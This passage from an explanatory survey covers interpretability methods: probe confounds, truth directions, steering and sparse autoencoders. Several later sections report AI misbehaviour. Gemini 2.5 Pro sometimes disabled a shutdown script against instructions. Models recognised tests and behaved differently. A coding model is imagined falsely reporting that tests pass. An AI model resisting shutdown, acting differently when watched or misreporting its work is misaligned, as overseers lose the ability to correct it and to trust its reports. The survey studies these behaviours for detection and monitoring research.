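*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds a second comparison, between a trained network and a copy with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found "significant" responses to social scenes in a dead salmon, because nobody had corrected for the number of tests. The paper looks for similar false findings in BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so that the network has learned nothing. Some of its activation components still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe classified the reviews better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations. For the probe, the paper recommends running it on both the trained and the random network and counting only the difference. Even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so this comparison shows how much a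 probe could have achieved from wording alone.

### Matched pairs, varied frames and fresh test sets

**Matched pairs** are the most direct remedy. The investigator pairs each positive prompt with a negative one that is as similar as possible, so that subtracting their activations cancels everything the two share. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 such pairs, each presenting the same task once as a user's request and once as a test, with style, length and topic matched. But something in the prompts still has to express the difference. In these pairs, wording that suggests an evaluation does so, such as an explicit mention of a benchmark, so the direction could represent "mentions a test" rather than "is a test".

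Each kind of match also mainly reduces the confound it targets. Kale and Vishwanath added different negatives to the training data of a probe that flagged 57% of clean twins and 96% of harmless text formatted like an attack. Adding twins cut the rate on twins to 22% but left the rate on formatted text at 89%. Adding formatted text cut the rate on formatted text to 12% but left the rate on twins at 37%. Adding both brought the rates down to 16% on twins and 9% on formatted text. However, in applications not seen in training, the probe trained with both caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Part of this drop came from where the threshold was set, since the new probe was better than the standard one at ranking those attacks above their twins.

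**Varied frames** balance the template across the two groups. If half of each group uses the template, its contribution to the difference in means is $(0.5 - 0.5)\,v = 0$. Devbunova's four-way design balances layout this way. But an investigator can only balance properties that someone has thought of, and varying the frames doesn't change the words inside them, as in the letter m example. New words have to be chosen separately, and each group needs many more than ten.

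**Fresh test sets** help most when they come from a different source and reverse a suspected confound, like the obedient falsehoods in square brackets. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) partly automated the search for such tests. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that differed most between reasoning and non-reasoning text. Inserting a few words that often accompany reasoning into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of them. For each of the rest, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No latent passed every test. The standard was strict, since it required a single latent to track reasoning under any paraphrase, and a model might well represent reasoning across many latents.

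A probe can rank new prompts well and still misclassify most of them because its threshold is wrong for those prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy helps show whether a failed test comes from the threshold or from poor ranking.

Passing a confound test rules out only the confounds that the test separates from the concept. Von Klinski and colleagues added training questions whose instructions called for the wrong answer, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. The resulting probe scored 1.00 on the square-bracket test and 0.98 on true and false answers given under the same false persona, which its training data had not included. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes also scored almost perfectly on all three of their confound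 tests, which covered obedience, the likelihood of the answer and the beliefs of the character being played. But its AUROC on the shared-persona answers was 0.17, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably further confounds they have not identified.

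## Is the concept one direction, and does the model use it?

A labelled design can go wrong even when perfectly matched groups rule out confounds. The investigator still makes four assumptions, each of which holds for only some concepts: that the concept is either present or absent, that the model represents it along one direction, that it does so at the chosen token and layer, and that the model uses the information the probe reads.

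### Concepts with more than two values

Sorting statements into true and false leaves no place for statements that are neither, such as a claim about a person who doesn't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore replace the two-way truth probe with a multi-class one. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, train a probe in each of 16 models to separate true statements from all others, then change the labels of statements that are neither true nor false and measure how far the boundary moves. The further it moves, the more the "truth direction" depends on the investigator's definition of truth.

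Other properties come in degrees. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment they gave the models the text "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40, and looked for neurons whose response tracked n. Ranking neurons by linear correlation found only those whose response rises or falls steadily with n. A criterion that allowed for curves also found, in every model, neurons that respond most to some middle value. A neuron that peaks around 20 has much the same average response to the numbers below 20 as to those above, so comparing small numbers with large ones would miss it.

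### Truth and negation

Truth is the best-studied test of whether a concept has a single direction. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an existing truth probe, a small neural network, for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained it on affirmative statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". At one late layer, the probe was 82% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of its training data, but only 37% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to just 57%.

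An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probe must have often given the opposite of the right answer. The "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed as an alternative to truth would explain this. Paris and France are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), accounted for the failure with two directions. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. In their model, the activation is roughly

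$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean for that kind of statement, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth flips with negation. (Here the vectors carry their lengths.) Going from false to true changes the activation by $2(t_G + t_P)$ in affirmative statements and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ in negated ones. A difference in means from affirmative statements therefore separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to

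$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

The probe transfers to negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if $t_P$ is longer, it ranks false ones above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

The product $\tau p$ also has a simple meaning:

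| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

It is $+1$ exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. So $t_P$ could represent whether the city is in the country. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found the same structure in Llama 2, with three perpendicular directions for whether the statement is true, whether it would be true without negation, and whether it contains a negation.

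Bürger and colleagues found their two-dimensional subspace in several models, and a detector based on $t_G$ identified simple lies with 95% accuracy and more realistic ones with 82%. But they examined only one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on those from layer 4 on, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

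Over the same layers, $t_G$ overtook $t_P$. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and after that $t_G$ explained more. Marks and Tegmark had seen a matching sequence in a LLaMA-2 model, where the axes for statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned, which are the three cases of the formula. The two-dimensional subspace thus looks like a stage in the computation at which the model has linked Paris with France but only partly taken the "not" into account.

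By the right layer, one direction can be enough for simple facts. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted $t_G$ in Qwen3-32B and reported an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal* on the forum LessWrong, a co-author conceded that $t_G$ may still be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every kind of text.

### One truth direction or several

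In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built sets of true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and trained probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. A probe trained on any one type of statement transferred well to the other four. But probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies (AUROC of about 0.55), where the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

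A single probe trained on all the types did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. So the model may have a shared truth direction even when two probes transfer poorly, because each probe's training data may not have distinguished that direction from others.

Nor does a small cosine similarity between two probe directions show that they read different things. Ying and colleagues' activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining dimensions and still give every statement nearly the same score. Weighting the similarity by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations corrects for this:

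$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

There is also evidence for more than one direction. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the types, removed its direction from the activations, and trained again. Repeating this produced five perpendicular directions, each of which separated true from false in every domain. After they removed the first four, probes trained on a single domain still worked in that domain but did little better than chance in others. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions range from general to specific and that the model contains them all at once. However, this method may count one feature more than once. If a logistic probe tilts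 away from a feature's direction to cancel noise, removing the probe's direction removes only part of the feature, so some of the later directions may be remnants of earlier ones.

A probe trained on simple statements can also fail on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer. A probe trained on the two-city version, which the model can solve without really counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements.

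### Circles, and two concepts under one label

Days of the week show how a labelled design can succeed and still miss the structure. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some models represent the seven days as points around a circle, in order. Suppose the points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A difference in means between "Monday" prompts and prompts about the other six days points straight at Monday. The scores along it are then:

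- Monday: 1
- Sunday and Tuesday: 0.62
- Saturday and Wednesday: −0.22
- Thursday and Friday: −0.90

A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday perfectly, and the same procedure works for each of the other six days. All seven directions lie in one plane, so the success of the seven probes doesn't show that there are seven separate features.

The circle is useful for arithmetic because adding days means turning around it. Two days after Monday is a turn of two sevenths, which lands on Wednesday. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B solved such problems, and their results indicate that the models use it to answer. They found the circle without labelled groups, using methods covered under "Clusters, factorisations and single neurons".

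One label can also cover two concepts. A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a contrast between the two groups mixes harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found a direction for each by reading different tokens. Harmfulness was clearest at the end of the user's request, and refusal at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make the model judge a harmless request to be harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. A probe that reads only the prompt's last token may therefore detect the coming refusal more than the harm.

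### Choosing the token and the layer

The best token for extracting a direction can vary with the type of concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues, whose steering benchmark of 512 concepts showed how much the token matters on average, also broke the results down by type. They compared the tokens that end every prompt and introduce the model's reply, including a marker that opens the header with the speaker's role and one that closes it. They extracted the directions with recursive feature machines, a nonlinear method that uses the direction to which its predictions are most sensitive. The table shows how often steering succeeded in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

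| Concepts | Opening marker | Closing marker | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Love of a place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Fields of expertise | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Earlier work used the closing marker, where moods can be steered almost every time but most fears appear impossible to steer. Using attention both to choose the token and to grade the labels raised the overall success rate to about 95%, so most of the concepts that had seemed unsteerable could be steered.

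Davarmanesh and colleagues also ranked layers by how often the chosen token attended significantly more to the concept's prefix than expected by chance. Steering the top-ranked layers worked better than steering the bottom-ranked ones. Steering every layer still worked best in the 8-billion-parameter model, but in a 70-billion-parameter model, steering about half the layers worked nearly as well as the best choice.

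Wu and colleagues found that the layer mattered just as much when they tested 24 concepts, such as Paris and freedom, in five Qwen3 models. They counted a concept as steerable if its direction raised the probability of words related to it relative to words related to a paired concept, the paired concept's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. At a fixed strength and a fixed layer two thirds of the way up, between 25% and 88% of concepts passed, with no clear relation to model size. When they chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and tested on the rest, 71% to 100% passed. Every model did best at a layer about 80% of the way up.

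The most useful token for detecting a concept may differ from prompt to prompt. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token in texts and images where people had marked which parts belong to a concept. Most marked tokens scored no higher than tokens in samples without the concept, but a few scored far higher. In one image dataset, most images with the concept had at least one token that outscored 98% of the tokens from images without it.

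Goldberg and colleagues compared ways of deciding whether a sample contains the concept, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. On three text datasets, using the highest-scoring token gave an F1 of 0.45 to 0.70, compared with 0.21 to 0.45 for the last token and 0.28 to 0.52 for the average over all tokens. Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only the top 5% to 10% of the marked tokens passed. Lower thresholds added more noise than signal.

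They explain the pattern by attention heads that both look for a concept direction and write along it. If $s_i$ is token $i$'s score, such a head updates it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}},$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive strengths. A token with a high score attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens and so gains the most. Take 22 tokens, with one scoring 2, one scoring 1 and the rest 0, and set $\lambda = \gamma = 1$. After one step the scores are about 3.42, 1.58 and 0.14. The top gap has grown from 1 to 1.84 and the lower one from 1 to 1.44, so the strongest token pulls away from the rest. Goldberg and colleagues found heads that partly fit this description for every concept they tested, and disabling them shrank the gaps more than disabling random heads did.

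### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A probe can find information in an activation that has no effect on the output. Later layers read the residual stream through their own weights, and if none of those weights respond to a direction $\hat v$, the model behaves the same whatever the activation's score along $\hat v$. To test whether a direction matters, researchers have to change it. They can remove it, which is called ablation, or steer along it:

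$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v \quad \text{(ablation)}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha \hat v \quad \text{(steering)}.$$

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) made an early and influential case for ablation in *Amnesic Probing*. For properties such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe on BERT's representations, removed the probe's direction, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. They then measured how much BERT's word predictions changed, using the removal of random directions as a control. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property changed BERT's predictions.

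Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments show the same mismatch for truth. With LLaMA-2-13B, adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" made probes more accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. But it cut the difference-in-means direction's score for making the model treat false statements as true from 0.71 to 0.26. Conversely, a direction derived from text with likely or unlikely endings classified truth poorly overall but had a steering score of 0.70. This may be partly because likely statements in the Spanish set are nearly always true.

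Ying and colleagues similarly found that steering along truth directions specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers. Steering along the general direction slightly lowered it, even though that direction classified statements from every domain well.

Neither steering nor ablation is conclusive. Steering can push activations to values the model never produces by itself, so the model may respond to a direction it doesn't normally rely on. Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses if another direction carries the same information. It can also exaggerate a feature's importance by removing parts of other features that overlap with it.

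More precise interventions copy part of the activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) searches for a small subspace whose contents produce the expected answer when copied this way. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it found one subspace for whether the sentences describe the same event and another for whether they are both affirmative or both negated. Copying both subspaces gave the expected answer more reliably than copying either alone. However, the effect of the second subspace depended on whether the events matched, so it can't be treated as a variable with one fixed meaning.

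### Language neurons in 17 models

Neurologists look for double dissociations, in which damage to one brain area impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. Wu and colleagues looked for one between Chinese and English in their 17 models. For each language, they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's prediction error. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero and measured the error on other sentences in both languages.

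Removing the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. Wu and colleagues also report that the sum of the two effects is significantly positive in every model, but a large Chinese effect can produce that result by itself. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the Chinese effect was 8.8 and the English effect was −4.2, so removing the English-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English.

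The result also depended on how Wu and colleagues measured importance. When they ranked neurons by how much more strongly each responds to one language, each language's effect was significant in seven of the nine models they tested. They call this a reversal, but on those counts the difference between the languages disappears rather than reverses. A neuron can respond strongly to Chinese without affecting the prediction of Chinese text, so the two rankings pick out different neurons.

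*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for disagreement. It compares each neuron's full range of values across seven languages, including the negative values that earlier measures treated as inactive. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it found English neurons whose disruption clearly damaged English, where two earlier measures had found none. Disrupting neurons specific to Chinese had almost no effect on Chinese, because 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with other languages, most often Japanese. Disrupting the group shared by Chinese and Japanese damaged both. In an experiment with only Chinese and English text, the shared neurons would look specific to Chinese.

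### When a reliable signal is enough

Some uses of probes don't require the model to use the direction. A monitor for lies or harmful requests, for example, only needs a score that rises when they occur, and a linear probe computes one with a single dot product per token. The general truth direction of Ying and colleagues is therefore a good choice for monitoring, though a poor one for steering.

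The signal must also be reliable in the cases the monitor is meant to catch. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed their answers were false. Detection of prompted lies improved as models became more capable. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained-in lies, though the study says they may still be useful alongside other tools. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to measure how reliable a deception monitor is.

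## Can the concept be named and labelled in advance?

Every labelled design begins with somebody choosing what to look for. The argument for searching without labels starts from that choice:

1. A labelled design finds only concepts that someone thought to label.
2. Models represent some features that nobody has thought of.
3. Some of those features matter for understanding models or making them safe.
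4. So labelled designs alone are not enough.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it is a modest one. It doesn't show that any method without labels works.

### What a labelled search can turn up

The first premise is nearly true by definition. A concept that the investigator doesn't propose gets no prompts, and so no direction.

Research with labelled prompts can still uncover features that nobody labelled. When truth probes failed on negated statements, Bürger and colleagues traced the failure to a second direction that the true and false labels had not specified. But people had to notice the failure and work out its cause. The search procedure itself is therefore still limited to the labelled concept, though researchers may discover others by studying its failures.

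### Features that nobody had thought to look for

Some of the evidence for the second premise is indirect. Sharkey and colleagues point out that image models recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Other models predict protein structures, which people cannot do unaided, so they may represent regularities that nobody knows about.

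The clearest direct case is a small transformer that Nanda and others analysed in 2023. It had learned modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the sum is too large. The network instead turned each number $a$ into waves, $\cos(2\pi k a/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi k a/p)$, where $p$ is the size of the dial and $k$ takes a few whole-number values. The identity $\cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y = \cos(x+y)$ and its counterpart for sines combine the waves for $a$ and $b$ into waves for $a+b$. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a score of roughly

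$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Making that answer stand out requires several values of $k$. With $p = 113$ and $k = 1$ alone, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. Adding a second term with $k = 40$ raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the off-by-one answer's to 0.39.

Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and an obvious labelled contrast, such as the numbers from 0 to 55 against those from 56 to 112, would have missed most of it. The wave with $k = 40$ goes up and down so often that its averages in the two groups differ by less than 4% of its height, so it almost vanishes from the difference in means. Someone who already knew about the wave could label each number by whether the wave is high or low there, and the wave would then show up clearly in the difference in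 means.

That network did nothing but modular addition, so it can't show how often a general language model has such features. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes newer cases from work by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic. One model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Before it began the second line, a unit for "rabbit" was already active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". Experiments that changed the activations confirmed that the model was planning ahead. When a model added 36 and 59, one unit represented a final digit of 5, another represented a sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50, and the two together gave 95.

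Rabbits and final digits are familiar concepts, but the researchers didn't know that the model would use them at that point. Peng and colleagues count such concepts as unknown, because their definition depends only on whether the researcher could have specified in advance the concept that answers the question. For example, a researcher may be familiar with surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline.

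The second premise is well supported in this sense. There is less evidence for features that match no concept people already have, but researchers probably undercount these because they can only document features they have managed to describe.

### When the label depends on what the model believes

For the third premise, Peng and colleagues cite a study of the human judgements that developers use to train chat models. The study used a sparse autoencoder to help find which features of a response predicted that people would prefer it. People often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer would want to know about both patterns before training on the data, but might never have thought to test for the second.

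Deception poses a different problem. Everyone working on AI safety has thought of it, but examples are hard to label, because the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Suppose a coding model reports "All tests pass" when one test has failed:

| What the model believes | What it is trying to do | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Report the result | Honest mistake |
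| A test failed | Follow an instruction to write a false report | Instructed falsehood |
| A test failed | Get the user to accept the work | Deception |

The output is identical in all three rows, so the investigator can't label it without already knowing the model's beliefs and aims, which are much of what the probe was supposed to reveal. This helps explain the shortage of confidently labelled examples that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* identifies.

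Investigators can also mislabel behaviour that looks deliberate. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of maths problems after being warned that it would be shut down before it could finish them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. If an investigator had labelled the earlier transcripts as wilful resistance, a probe trained on them might have learned to detect conflicting instructions instead.

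One workaround is to tell the model to lie, so that the label is known in advance. But a detector described earlier, which separated such lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, missed nearly all spontaneous lies. Nanda, Engels and colleagues similarly warn that detectors that respond to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

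Another workaround is to infer what the model believes from its written reasoning, but that evidence is getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes cases from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so, and corroborates them with independent methods. Labelling those transcripts by what the model wrote would have put them in the wrong group.

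Unsupervised methods only partly solve the problem of unreliable labels. Such a method might isolate a feature for deception without wrongly labelled examples distorting its direction. But someone would still have to recognise the feature, and to rule out that it represents mistakes or role-play, they would need the same confidently labelled examples that a supervised method needs.

### Could a language model write the list?

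If the limit is which concepts people think to label, a language model could propose thousands of concepts and write the prompts for each. The persona-vector pipeline already writes both groups of prompts from a trait's name and a short description. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) also has the language model propose the concepts. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Texas is", the model suggests concepts that may be involved. For each concept that a person accepts, it writes new prompts with the same sentence structure but different content. Fixed rules then group the units of a small Gemma model by how they respond to these prompts.

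These groups were more coherent than groups based on geometric similarity, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.183 on a measure of how consistently units respond most to the same type of token. But Birardi tested only five starting prompts, and the units came from a method that uses no concept labels, so the proposed concepts described features rather than helping to find them. The pipeline also failed on a French prompt when the new prompts were in English, and improved once Birardi added French ones. An automated prompt writer can therefore overlook a relevant property, as a person can.

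Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, plans a more capable assistant that would turn a question about a model into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it. The user could then start from a question instead of a concept. For example, they could ask whether a model treats users differently once it has inferred something about their identity and, if so, "along what axis". If it can be built and its answers can be trusted, the assistant would do much of the work that now limits labelled designs.

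Peng and colleagues reply that even when a language model proposes the concepts, the method still depends on prior knowledge of them, which now comes from the language model. This is correct, but it matters only if the model's proposals leave out something important.

The position paper's best evidence that this happens is a comparison by Movva and others on tasks such as finding what makes people click on headlines. Hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder were more often statistically significant than those from prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful. Movva is also a lead author of the position paper. The comparison dates from 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so it would be worth repeating.

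### Known dangers and finite lists

A second objection is that people can already name the concepts that matter most for safety. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Nanda describes the remedy in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the activations for prompts like "you are talking to a real user" from those for prompts like "you're in a test", and steered the model against the resulting direction. The measured rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

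Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who thinks the important problems all involve known concepts would see no reason to put more work into sparse autoencoders. They reply that many fields have important questions involving unknown concepts. A more direct reply for safety is that people may know the danger without knowing its cause. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on which aspects of the situation drove the model's decisions. An investigator can then name the behaviour but can't write prompts with and without its cause, because the cause is what they are trying to find.

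The objection is stronger for monitoring, where a finite list may be enough. A monitor for stolen passwords needs to recognise the theft, whatever led to it. Labels also help with detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

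Yet the list can't simply grow to cover everything. If each probe wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and the errors are independent, then $K$ probes together flag a share of

$$1 - 0.999^K$$

of harmless messages. That is about 10% for 100 probes and 63% for 1,000. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms at the cost of missing more real cases. Somebody therefore has to decide which concepts deserve a place on the list, and unsupervised methods can suggest candidates. Shone and Dunlap's neurons, for example, also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. A search like that can run occasionally, while labelled probes do the daily monitoring.

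### What two laboratories changed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for "pragmatic interpretability" in a post by Nanda, Engels and colleagues on 1 December 2025. The team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. It now chooses problems that bear on the safety of future AI and measures progress with objective tasks.

One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. For a long time, the team judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, without knowing how much accuracy would be useful. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover unexpected things, such as features for whether a model knows facts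 about the person or place in a prompt.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that researchers who know what they are looking for should build a dataset for it. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders because it thought the field was investing too much in them for the benefits, not because it thought they were useless. It still lists unsupervised discovery among the things interpretability is particularly good at.

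The team recommends exploring for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could test whether a discovery is real and useful. In one such task, researchers try to find a hidden goal that has been trained into a model, without being told what it is.

One commenter on the post objected that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be used. The post concedes that open-ended research may produce the largest discoveries and says part of the field should pursue it. Others defend the more ambitious aim of understanding networks fully from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* contrasts the two positions and argues that each misses something.

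Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. The safety work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

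Someone building a monitor can start from a named concept, but someone searching for root causes often can't, so Anthropic still needs some way to discover concepts it didn't expect. Both teams have moved away from trying to list everything a model represents, but they still need to find the particular feature behind a surprising behaviour.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks that start from a known concept from tasks that aim to find one. Detecting mentions of dogs and making a model less sycophantic are tasks of the first kind. Finding out what predicts engagement with a headline, or what a model represents while it adds, is a task of the second kind. Sparse autoencoders have often done worse than simple methods on the first kind and have done well on the second. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend them for discovering unknown concepts, even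 if other tools are better for acting on known ones.

The same tool might do well at discovery but badly at detection or steering, because an unreliable latent directly harms those two tasks. In discovery, the latent only has to lead a researcher to the right idea. Once the researcher has a description such as "headlines that mention protests", they can use labelled methods as a second stage of discovery, labelling texts for that concept and testing it on those labels without using the latent again.

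The proposed distinction fits the results that Peng and colleagues cite, but they drew it to explain those results, so it needs new tests. Failures of discovery are also easier to overlook than failures of detection, because most discovery tasks, unlike detection tasks, don't have a correct answer for every text.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to sparse autoencoders in particular. In the headline study, the researchers kept the latents that best predicted engagement, so they used an engagement label for every headline, though not a concept label. Their hypotheses were worse without the sparse autoencoder. But the autoencoder was trained on numerical summaries of whole texts, so its latents describe patterns in headlines, and the researchers did not need to show that a language model uses them. Shone and Dunlap's auditor found hidden behaviours with ordinary neurons.

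Peng and colleagues also qualify their view on known concepts, noting that sparse autoencoders are becoming more competitive there. To test their position directly, researchers could hide behaviours in several models and give investigators equal time and computing power to find them. Some investigators would use sparse autoencoders, some would use other unsupervised methods, and some would use labelled prompts for concepts that a language model had proposed. The researchers could then score each group's findings against the behaviours they had hidden.

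## Methods that drop the labels but keep chosen prompts or behaviours

Investigators who don't label concepts may still write the prompts, pair them, or sort the model's outputs into types, and each choice affects what the search can find. The table orders methods by how much investigators supply, from most to least.

| What the investigator supplies | Methods |
|---|---|
| A concept label for every prompt | Difference in means, probes |
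| Matched pairs, without knowing which member has the concept | Contrast-consistent search |
| Prompts, plus a sorting of the model's outputs into behaviours | Causal differentiating concepts |
| Prompts alone | Unsupervised steering vectors, style axes |
| A general corpus of text | Sparse autoencoders |

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) describes its approach to honesty steering as self-supervised. Nobody has to mark which answer is better, and the model writes no answers during training. But the prompts come in pairs that share a question and differ in a persona phrase, such as "You are honest". The phrase names the concept, and the investigator knows which prompt contains it, so the pairs still carry a concept label.

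### Contrast-consistent search

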